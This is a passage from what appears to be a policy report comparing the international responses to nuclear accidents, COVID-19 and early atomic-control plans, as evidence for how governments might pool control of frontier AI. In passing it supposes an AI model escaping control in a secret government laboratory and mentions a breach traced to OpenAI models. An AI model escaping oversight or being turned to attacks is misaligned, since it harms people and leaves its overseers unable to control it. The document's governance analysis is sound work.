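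| Accident | Harm | National response | International response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | No immediate deaths, perhaps 100 to 240 later cancers | Britain closed the site's two reactors and passed a licensing law | None | – |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | No injuries | Stricter regulation and a new industry inspection body | Voluntary guidelines, incident reports and plant reviews | 10 months to about four years |
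| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, thousands of predicted cancer deaths | Soviet design changes; Italy closed its plants | Two binding conventions, a world operators' association and a safety convention | Five months, three years and eight years |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Mass evacuation, an estimated 130 later cancer deaths | Japan halted all its reactors; Germany decided to close its own | A non-binding plan and a non-binding declaration | Six months and four years |

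### Windscale

In October 1957, workers at Windscale in north-west England found a fire in the core of a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Radioactive iodine spread across England and into mainland Europe, and the authorities poured away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland.

Britain never restarted either of Windscale's reactors. In 1959, Parliament required commercial reactors to have licences but exempted the state authority that ran the site. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report of the official inquiry, largely because he feared it would harm talks on nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public did not see the report until 1988. Other governments took no joint action.

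Eleven days before the fire, a waste tank exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, contaminating a large region. The Soviet government kept the explosion secret for decades.

### Three Mile Island and INPO

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. Very little radiation escaped, but around 140,000 people left their homes, according to The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, and its report led to major reforms at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, including better operator training and emergency planning.

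That December, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, Pate quotes the Kemeny Commission's conclusion that following government rules is not enough to guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and enforce its own standards. INPO sent teams of experienced operators to inspect every American plant. It also shared performance figures among its members, which pressured the worst plants to improve.

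The companies had a financial reason to accept this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. Devanney, a blogger who harshly criticises the government regulator, argues that after Three Mile Island the companies realised they were in effect insuring one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance, so membership, though formally voluntary, is close to compulsory.

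The international response was weaker than IAEA officials wanted. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. The agency's board of governors turned both down because it thought guidelines would be enough.

The Option Space attributes the lack of treaties to the nature of the accident, which revealed failures that the United States could fix alone but no gap in international law. Eklund's proposals count against this explanation because IAEA officials had seen the gap and suggested how to fill it, though no country had yet suffered because of it.

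The accident did encourage voluntary cooperation. The IAEA had long tried to set up a global system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants but met resistance, apparently because companies considered the information confidential. A group of mostly Western countries began a trial system in January 1980, and in 1983 the IAEA opened it to any of its members that wanted to join. The IAEA also began offering safety reviews in which foreign experts spend about three weeks at a plant, but only if the host country asks.

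### Chernobyl and the conventions

Soviet officials had several warnings before the Chernobyl disaster. Accidents at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 revealed major weaknesses in the same design, and a fault in the control rods appeared at a reactor in Lithuania in 1983. Fischer writes that the authorities knew of the defects and did little or nothing about them. He finds no sign that they tried to apply the lessons of Three Mile Island.

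On 26 April 1986, during a badly run test, Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded. Radiation sickness killed 28 people within three months, and two more died of other injuries. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year. A 1996 international conference predicted about 6,600 fatal cancers over 85 years among the 7.1 million people living in contaminated areas. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) gives a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 cancer deaths, but notes that others dispute it.

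Two days after the explosion, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Hans Blix, by then the IAEA's director general, went to Moscow in early May. Over the next few weeks, the agency's board approved work on the two conventions it had rejected after Three Mile Island. Experts drafted them in July and August, and the IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

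One reason for the speed was that the IAEA already existed. It had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and members from both sides of the Cold War. According to *The Option Space*, governments would probably have taken years if they had needed to create a new forum first. IAEA staff and national experts had also prepared recommendations on both subjects after Three Mile Island, which the drafters could build on.

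The terms were also easy to accept. Under the notification convention, a state must tell other countries "forthwith" about an accident whose radiation could significantly affect them. The Centre for International Law's text of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets states choose whether to report other accidents, so an accident like Three Mile Island, deep inside a large country, would probably not have to be reported abroad. States must keep a contact point available at all times, which is more than the United States and China have publicly agreed for their AI incident channel. The convention needed only three states' consent to take effect, which it did on 27 October 1986. OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties.

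The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* took effect the following February. It sets up a way to request and offer help, but lets each state decide whether to help and on what terms.

### From INPO to a world association

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on INPO's model. It held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989, during the Cold War. According to WANO's own history, the accident ended any illusion that operators could work only within their own companies or countries. Through the association, operators review one another's plants and share performance data. It now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors.

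Three Mile Island therefore had a delayed international effect. The accident injured nobody but led to an American inspection system, and Chernobyl, a worse accident seven years later, gave operators elsewhere a reason to copy it. This is the strongest evidence in the nuclear record that incidents can build on one another. But operators used WANO to share advice and information, and gave it no say over which reactors a country could build.

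### The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety

IAEA officials had wanted a convention on the safety of nuclear power since the 1960s. Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed one in 1991, and governments adopted it in June 1994. It took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts 95 ratifications.

Each party must have a licensing system and a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. It must report on its safety measures at meetings held at least every three years, where other governments can question it. A country that cannot bring an unsafe plant up to standard should shut the plant as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date.

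The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) describes itself as an "incentive Convention" and covers only civil power plants on land. Its preamble reaffirms that "responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the State having jurisdiction". The drafters declined to make the IAEA's detailed safety codes binding because they feared locking in standards that would need to change. Even after Chernobyl, the worst accident in the history of nuclear power, governments agreed to explain their safety decisions to one another but not to give up control over them.

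### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. AI Impacts cites a model that predicts 130 cancer deaths from the radiation, probably too few to detect among cancer deaths from other causes.

Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some. Germany decided to close its own and finished in 2023. The IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan in September 2011. Switzerland then tried to amend the 1994 convention to require stronger protection against radioactive releases, including upgrades at existing plants. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. In February 2015, the parties settled for the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has similar aims but no legal force.

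### What happened to American reactor costs

In the nuclear industry, regulatory ratcheting usually means that safety rules keep tightening, including for plants already under construction. Critics blame it for making American reactors so expensive.

Construction cost is usually measured as overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders could finish it instantly and pay no interest. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that this rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after Three Mile Island. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke takes these figures from a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus.

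New rules could force builders to redesign a half-finished plant, or to tear out completed work and redo it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island reinforced a trend toward stricter rules that had already begun. The number of official guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Companies had also cancelled many planned reactors before the accident.

Comparing plants finished before and after the accident also exaggerates the accident's effect. If two companies started similar reactors in 1972 and one took six years while the other took 12, the faster one would count as pre-accident and the slower one as post-accident, even if the accident had made no difference to either.

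However, overnight costs exclude interest, one of the main costs of delay. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) criticised Lovering and her colleagues for relying on this measure. If a company spreads its spending evenly over construction and pays interest at 5% above inflation, interest adds about 13% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and about 32% if it takes 11. If construction time rises from five years to 11, a 2.8-fold rise in overnight cost therefore becomes a rise of about 3.3 times with interest included.

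### How much of the rise did regulation cause?

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the costs of a standard American reactor design. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Pielke cites this figure as evidence of the effect of changing regulations. Regulations added to these indirect costs, but so did poor management and late design changes, so the 72% doesn't measure regulation's share of the increase.

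Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to isolate that share for one part of the plant, the airtight containment building around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and checks interfering with construction. They attributed another 30% or so to research and development, mainly a new design with a much thicker steel shell, and the rest to other declines in workers' performance. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or other crews were in the way.

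The 30% estimate does not settle the dispute. The building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the plant's total, and some of the design changes counted as research were meant to improve safety. Regulation was an important cause of the rise in costs, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the rise.

Other countries' experience also makes it hard to blame rising costs on safety rules alone. Lovering and her colleagues, summarizing their 2016 Breakthrough Institute paper *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, describe the United States as an outlier among seven countries and find no inherent tendency for nuclear costs to rise. South Korea, where one company built similar reactors repeatedly, cut its costs by about 40%. Koomey and colleagues accuse Lovering's group of choosing its data selectively. Even in the United States, the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, under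 construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, blames more recent overruns on regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

The American case shows that accumulated rules can help slow a dangerous technology without a ban or a treaty. After Three Mile Island, no American company began building a new power reactor for about three decades. But the American slowdown did not stop other countries. Over the past two decades, American nuclear generation has stayed roughly flat, while China's has grown by almost 800% from a very low base. The American government now wants to build again, and MIT Climate reports that the government is arranging deals for a larger fleet of reactors and promising loans to pay for them.

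### Does a worse accident bring a stronger response?

The severity of a nuclear accident does not by itself predict the response to it. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the top rating on the seven-level accident scale that the IAEA helped design, but only Chernobyl led to binding treaties. Windscale and Three Mile Island are both rated level 5, yet Windscale led to no international action and Three Mile Island led to several voluntary programmes.

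This comparison is imperfect because level 7 has no upper limit. Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, and much of it blew out over the Pacific, so the accident was less severe for other countries than the shared rating implies.

Eklund's two conventions are better evidence. The same agency rejected them in 1979 but adopted conventions on the same subjects in 1986. The main difference was that radiation had by then crossed borders, and governments had learned about it from Swedish instruments before the Soviet government told them. The number of deaths seems to have mattered less, since dam failures have killed far more people than the explosion at Chernobyl did without leading to comparable treaties.

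Fukushima also came after governments had taken the easiest steps, which were conventions on notification, assistance and safety. The next step would have been binding technical requirements or compulsory inspections, which would have constrained governments more. Governments elsewhere could blame the tsunami and conclude that their own plants were safe. If AI follows the same pattern, the first serious incident to cross borders could produce an agreement quickly, while a similar one later would achieve less.

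### Could a longer ratchet have led to pooling?

On the ladder from a hotline to pooling, nuclear accidents took governments as far as compulsory notification and regular questioning by other governments. Safety standards remained mostly advisory, inspections by foreign experts remained voluntary, and civil reactors remained under national control.

At one point, governments even weakened international oversight of nuclear safety. The IAEA's founding statute gave it the right to require safety measures in projects it assisted and to send inspectors to check them. The agency never formally appointed any safety inspectors, and in 1976 its board replaced routine safety inspections with advisory visits that needed the host's agreement. Governments did not restore the original system after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

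Countries did accept more outside review than the law required. Chernobyl led more industrialised countries to ask for plant reviews, and by the end of 1995 the IAEA had carried out 79 of them in 28 countries. Of its members with working power reactors, only Belgium, India and Kazakhstan had not received one. Fischer says the agency's advice was usually influential, even though governments could ignore it. With more time, these near-universal voluntary reviews might have become compulsory.

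That would still have left governments to decide which reactors to build, and nothing in the record suggests they were moving towards giving up that decision. The last binding step after an accident was the 1994 convention, and none followed Fukushima. More time alone would probably not have led governments to pool control.

This is only moderate evidence about AI, because governments may not have needed to pool control of reactors. According to Fischer, Western and developing countries with nuclear power had no serious accidents in the 18 years after Three Mile Island. National regulation worked fairly well in those countries. If national rules repeatedly failed to contain AI, governments might face more pressure to pool control than they ever did with reactors.

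### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Nuclear accidents were far apart. Twenty-one years passed between Windscale and Three Mile Island, and 25 between Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is only 14 years away. AI incidents have been more frequent, which could lead to successively stricter rules sooner, but only if people do not get used to the incidents.

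Fallout also made Chernobyl hard to hide and easy to trace. An AI accident leaves no equivalent physical evidence in other countries. In the July breach, even OpenAI took days to trace the attack to its own models. If a model escaped control in a secret government laboratory and did no damage abroad, other countries might never know. The Kyshtym explosion shows that a government could hide even a major nuclear accident when little of the contamination reached other countries.

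AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, as no existing body has comparable technical staff and the confidence of both Washington and Beijing. Governments could create one before a disaster, but Chernobyl suggests that it would need to include both countries and already have draft agreements to be useful within months of the disaster.

The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. American power companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and sharing what they learn from a failure may reveal how their best models work. Governments' incentives differ too. Notifying a neighbour about a nuclear accident caused a state some embarrassment but didn't weaken its strategic position. Governments were not racing to build the most dangerous civil reactors, but the frontier AI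 systems they most want to build may also be the most dangerous.

The Windscale and Kyshtym accidents are closer to the AI case in this respect, because both sites made plutonium for weapons during an arms race. Britain and the Soviet Union each concealed what had gone wrong, and neither accident led to an international agreement.

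## Did COVID-19 lead states to pool control?

Nuclear accidents killed thousands of people at most, so they are weak evidence of how rival governments respond to much deadlier disasters. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million more deaths than would be expected in normal years. It reached almost every country and set off the deepest global recession since the Second World War. Governments still collected taxes, held elections and negotiated by video, and none collapsed because of the disease.

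The pandemic was therefore very severe but left capacity largely intact. Pooling control would have meant letting a shared authority decide, for example, which experiments laboratories could run or who received vaccines first. No major government proposed that, though some people proposed steps towards it.

### Proposals and results

In May 2021, an independent panel convened by the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) made the boldest official proposals. The panel, chaired by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, wanted the WHO to have the power to send investigators to outbreak sites at short notice and to publish what it learned without the affected government's approval, but governments adopted neither proposal.

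| Proposal | What had happened by December 2026 | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and share vaccines through one global scheme | COVAX delivered less than half its 2021 target | None, since states could still buy separately |
| Strengthen the rules on reporting outbreaks | Governments amended them in 2024, but the United States rejected the changes | Incident notification |
| Give investigators access at short notice | Governments did not agree | Inspection |
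| Sign a treaty on pandemics | Governments adopted a text in 2025, but nobody can sign it yet | Shared standards |
| Limit research that makes viruses more dangerous | A few countries changed their own rules | Shared standards, as advice only |

### COVAX and the scramble for vaccines

COVAX was an attempt to buy vaccines for the whole world and distribute them fairly. WHO's *COVAX Announces new agreement, plans for first deliveries* set out a plan for 2021 to secure two billion doses and protect at least 20% of the population in each participating economy. At least 1.3 billion of those doses would go to 92 poorer economies. China joined in October 2020, but the United States and Russia had still not joined that December, according to FDAnews' *COVAX Secures Almost 2 Billion COVID-19 Vaccine Doses for Poorer Nations*. In January 2021, after Joe Biden became president, the United States said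 it would join.

By 30 December 2021, COVAX had delivered roughly 910 million doses, about 45% of its original goal. A third of those arrived in December, according to Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022).

Rich countries had ordered early. By mid-November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, roughly half of them for high-income countries with 14% of the world's people. COVAX had to compete with buyers who could pay more and hoarded doses, according to The Vibes' *Covax delivers one billionth Covid-19 vaccine dose*.

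Export bans made the shortage worse. India, then suffering a severe wave of infections, barred COVAX's main supplier, the Serum Institute of India, from exporting its vaccines. This was the most serious of several supply problems that led COVAX to cut its 2021 target to 930 million doses (Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Delivers One Billionth COVID-19 Vaccine* describes the cut). Governments had also restricted exports earlier, when masks and medicines were scarce. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports because of the pandemic.

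By the end of 2021, health workers had given about nine billion vaccine doses worldwide. Giving two doses to a fifth of the people in every country would have taken only about 3.2 billion. Manufacturers had therefore made more than enough to meet the 20% goal everywhere, but national governments decided where most of the doses went.

COVAX eventually came close to its first target. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that administered it, says COVAX had delivered nearly 1.9 billion doses to 146 economies by the end of 2022, about 90% of them to lower-income economies. Gavi calls this the fastest and most complex vaccine deployment ever. COVAX was a large aid programme, but its members kept the right to buy vaccines for themselves first.

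### The amended health regulations

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. In June 2024, governments amended them to create a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. It applies when a disease is spreading widely or likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption, and requires a coordinated international response. The amendments also set up a committee to help countries apply the rules and a mechanism to coordinate funding.

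A declaration of a pandemic emergency does not let the WHO order anyone to do anything. It can only issue recommendations, as before.

The United States had proposed a stronger rule in January 2022, under which a country would have 48 hours to accept or refuse an offer of outside experts and should explain any refusal to the WHO, which would pass the explanation on to other governments. Even under this proposal, every country could still have kept investigators out. The final amendments did not include it, and in July 2025 a different American administration rejected all the amendments as a threat to national sovereignty.

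### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

WHO members began negotiating a pandemic treaty after a special meeting in December 2021. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, a committee approved the treaty on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, and the full assembly adopted it the next day. Eleven countries abstained in the committee vote, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Italy. The United States didn't take part in the vote because it was already leaving the organisation.

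The text in WHO (2025) requires each party to have national plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks and to report periodically on its progress. Many of its duties apply only "as appropriate" or as far as a country's resources allow. It also includes commitments to spread the manufacture of medical products more widely, which Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly* describes as the first of their kind in any international agreement.

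The most specific provision responds to the failure of vaccine sharing. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that 20% and offer the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to need. Governments and companies would still control the other 80%. The agreement discourages excessive national stockpiles and unnecessary trade barriers but bans neither.

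The text was meant to fix the failures of the pandemic, but it rules out pooling control. Article 22 explicitly denies the WHO any authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require it to turn away travellers, impose vaccine mandates or order lockdowns. The body that reviews compliance must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Disputes between two countries go to arbitration only if both agree, and any party can give notice to withdraw after two years.

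### The missing annex and the American withdrawal

Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. After that, it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to develop vaccines. Many developing countries fear that they will share these quickly and then wait for the vaccines, as they did in 2021. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that at the assembly in May 2026, developing countries insisted on binding contracts that would link access to samples and sequences with a share of the benefits from the start. The assembly extended the talks by a year.

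African governments want countries or regions to keep the samples and data, so that a manufacturer would need an access agreement with them as well as a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The European Union has instead proposed a hybrid model. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, both plans include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, but they differ on where the material should be kept and when a manufacturer's obligations should begin.

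At the ninth round of talks in November 2026, Pakistan's delegates said that countries would share quickly only if they could see what they would get in return. They were responding to the argument that companies could get genetic sequences elsewhere (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The round ended without an annex, and governments now aim to have one ready for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

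Everyone in these talks agrees that pandemics are dangerous, but they disagree about what each side should get in return for giving up something valuable. Governments that wanted to pool frontier AI would have to bargain in a similar way over profits, military uses and access to the systems, probably with much more at stake.

Meanwhile, the United States, which had been the WHO's largest funder, responded to the pandemic in part by leaving the organisation. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. His order cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its lack of independence from other governments and how little China contributed compared with America. It also ended American participation in the treaty talks.

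### Research on dangerous pathogens

The closest parallel to frontier AI is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause more severe disease. Supporters say this research helps scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while critics say it could start the kind of pandemic it aims to prevent. As with frontier AI, a small number of expert teams do work that could harm people everywhere if it went wrong.

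Some national rules changed. China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, requires official approval for experiments with highly dangerous pathogens, though legislators had begun work on it before the pandemic. In May 2025, Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. He also paused federal funding for such work in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. This partly restored an earlier funding pause, which covered some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017. Funding rules do not stop privately funded work.

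International rules hardly changed. The WHO published nonbinding guidance on responsible research in 2022. The Pandemic Agreement calls for national plans to cover laboratory safety, such as through training and secure transport, but does not limit which experiments scientists may do. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but has no inspectors, and it permits research for peaceful purposes. Several countries, including India and Brazil, have announced new maximum-containment laboratories since the pandemic began, so the disaster also created demand for more work with dangerous pathogens.

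In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory should have been enough to ban the riskiest research. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about leaks, which happened fairly regularly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban would have sacrificed little, because few scientists do this work and it has produced negligible benefits. They wrote in August 2025 that the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and that the issue had become so political that a ban might be harder to get than before.

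A rough calculation supports their reasoning. If there is a 10% chance that laboratory work caused one pandemic in the past 50 years, and that pandemic killed 15 million people, the expected toll is 30,000 deaths a year. Research with that many expected deaths would need very large benefits to justify it.

But researchers in a laboratory accident could have caught a natural virus, rather than an altered one, while collecting samples from bats or handling them afterwards. In that case, a ban on gain-of-function research would not have prevented the accident, and stricter rules on fieldwork and laboratory safety would have been better. This objection affects which rule governments should have chosen, but it does not explain why they adopted no binding international rule of either kind.

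Commercial interests do not explain it either. Gain-of-function research earns little money, employs few people and gives no country a clear military lead. Governments would have far more to lose by accepting joint limits on frontier AI. However, few voters had heard of gain-of-function research before 2020, while AI is already a major subject of diplomacy between the United States and China.

### The quarrel over the origin

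Scientists still do not know whether the virus first infected people through animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or through an accident involving one of the city's laboratories.

Early in 2021, a joint team of Chinese and foreign experts visited Wuhan and judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the question needed more study and that the team had struggled to get raw data. That July, China rejected a plan for a second investigation that would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories. A WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided genetic sequences from many early patients or enough information about the laboratories' work.

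American intelligence agencies also disagree about the origin of the virus. The Central Intelligence Agency said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely, while several other agencies had favoured a natural one. China's government has suggested that the virus might have come from the United States.

The quarrel obstructed cooperation beyond the investigation. The UN Security Council took more than three months to back a call for a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. After Australia asked for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because exporters were selling it too cheaply. Other governments could see that asking for an inquiry might lead China to restrict their trade.

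The possibility of a laboratory leak also gave China and the United States reasons to avoid common rules for laboratories. If China had accepted inspections, many people would have taken this as an admission that something had gone wrong in Wuhan. American politicians who believed in a leak could treat it as evidence of Chinese negligence and secrecy, and so as a reason to cut off money to Chinese laboratories. Their belief did not lead them to propose opening American laboratories to foreign inspectors.

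Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but the best evidence about COVID-19 was inside China, where the government that might have been at fault controlled access to it. The same could be true of the records of an AI disaster, unless inspectors already had a right to see them.

A clear answer about the origin of COVID-19 might not have produced an agreement. Proof of a laboratory leak would have increased the pressure to regulate laboratories, but it might also have led to demands for compensation and made China even less cooperative. Much of that pressure would have disappeared if investigators had proved that the virus came from animals. Without a clear answer, each government could act on the explanation it preferred.

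### Where governments and scientists cooperated faster

Cooperation outside treaty talks went better. A Chinese-led team released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than 11 months later. Scientists around the world eventually added more than 15 million genomes to a shared database. Much of this cooperation happened despite governments. Chinese authorities closed the laboratory of the team's leader the day after the first genome was released.

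Central banks also moved quickly. In March 2020, the US Federal Reserve made it cheaper for five other major central banks to borrow dollars, then opened similar arrangements with nine more within days. By late May, the total borrowed was close to $450 billion. The Federal Reserve already had permanent arrangements with the first five and had used temporary ones with the other nine during the 2008 financial crisis, so nobody had to design a system in the emergency. But the Federal Reserve alone decided who could borrow, and it did not include China. The United States and China did cooperate in April 2020, when the G20 group of large economies agreed to suspend debt payments by the poorest countries.

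Members of the European Union went further by letting the European Commission negotiate vaccine purchases for all 27 countries and agreeing in July 2020 to borrow up to €750 billion together. This pooling of decisions was real but limited, and it happened among allies that, unlike rival AI powers, already shared an executive, a court and a budget.

The pandemic also seems a weak test of the severity dilemma. It had no known human cause, so governments could not identify an activity to stop. No state had to give up a technology that it hoped would make it dominant. And since COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the people it infected, governments could reasonably think that vaccines and better preparation were enough. An AI disaster with the same death toll and an undisputed cause might change more minds. Governments' inaction on laboratories is harder to excuse on these grounds, because they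 knew of a possible human cause and could have acted on it.

The Pandemic Agreement was also quick for a treaty. Governments adopted it a little over five years after the WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted eight years after Chernobyl. But the Pandemic Agreement has yet to take effect. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which required only 40 ratifications, took effect 21 months after adoption. If governments finish the annex in May 2027 and ratify at the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect in February 2029, nine years after the emergency began.

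If an AI agreement took nine years, the chance that it would come before very capable AI is about 38% on Erdil's forecast, 5% on Kokotajlo's and 3% on Christiano's. These figures use the same assumptions as the earlier table of forecasts.

### Did more deaths bring more control?

SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed 774 people before governments contained it in July 2003. Less than two years later, they adopted a major revision of the International Health Regulations. The revision required countries to report possible international emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them, and it let the WHO use unofficial reports. It also let the WHO's director-general declare an emergency over the objections of the country where it began.

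COVID-19 killed at least 19,000 times as many people as SARS, but the amendments and treaty that followed it arguably gave the WHO less new authority than the revision after SARS. This is partly because officials had been working on the earlier revision since 1995, and SARS gave governments a reason to finish it. Relations between the United States and China were also much better in 2005 than in 2025.

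Nohrstedt and colleagues found a weak link between the severity of natural disasters and policy change. Judging by COVID-19, the link may also be weak at much higher death tolls, at least when rivals dispute the cause.

COVID-19 also casts doubt on two values in this reference's worked example. Its death toll falls between the example's rows for a million and a hundred million dead, which implies a willingness to pool control (W) of about 0.65 and a capacity to do so (C) of about 0.33. Capacity was clearly higher than that during the pandemic, and willingness was probably much lower. Because states made no serious move towards pooling control, someone who had thought a W of 0.65 and a W of 0.05 equally plausible should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 73%, or somewhat less if they think a pandemic is weak evidence about AI.

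The original values imply a 21% chance that governments would want a joint authority and be able to create one. Correcting W to 0.05 and C to 0.9 lowers that chance to less than 5%. Neither figure accounts for whether the authority would come in time.

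## Has any catastrophe made rival states pool control?

The Second World War killed more than 60 million people and ended with two atomic bombs that convinced many people that another such war could destroy civilisation. Governments then made two serious attempts to pool control of industries they needed for war. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on joint control of atomic energy, but France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel under a common authority.

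### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Some people wanted international control before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them, with little effect, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiating. After American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, international control became official American policy within months. By the end of December, Stalin had agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

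Every reason that Zaidi and Dafoe give for this openness to radical ideas came from the war or the bomb. People expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in the next war, and ordinary politics had failed to prevent the last one. The United States was already creating new international institutions, and the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for international control of it.

In January 1946, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study the problem. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants, who finished a detailed plan in March. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they proposed a UN body called the Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's useful uranium and thorium, run all the mines and refineries, and build and operate every plant that could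 make material for bombs. This would have fully pooled control, since governments would no longer have decided what dangerous plants to build.

The consultants did not think inspectors alone could police national programmes. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to show that a lawful mine was secretly supplying a weapons programme. Giving the Authority the sole right to mine uranium would make any other mine a violation, whatever its purpose.

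The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none could gain a large advantage by seizing the plants on its own soil. If a country did seize them, the others would know before it could build a bomb.

Countries could still run research reactors, and later power stations, under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing fuel in this way is technically impossible. Even if governments had adopted the plan, countries could have used their licensed reactors to develop a bomb.

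### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The permanent members of the Security Council could not veto those punishments. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate control system was working.

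Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

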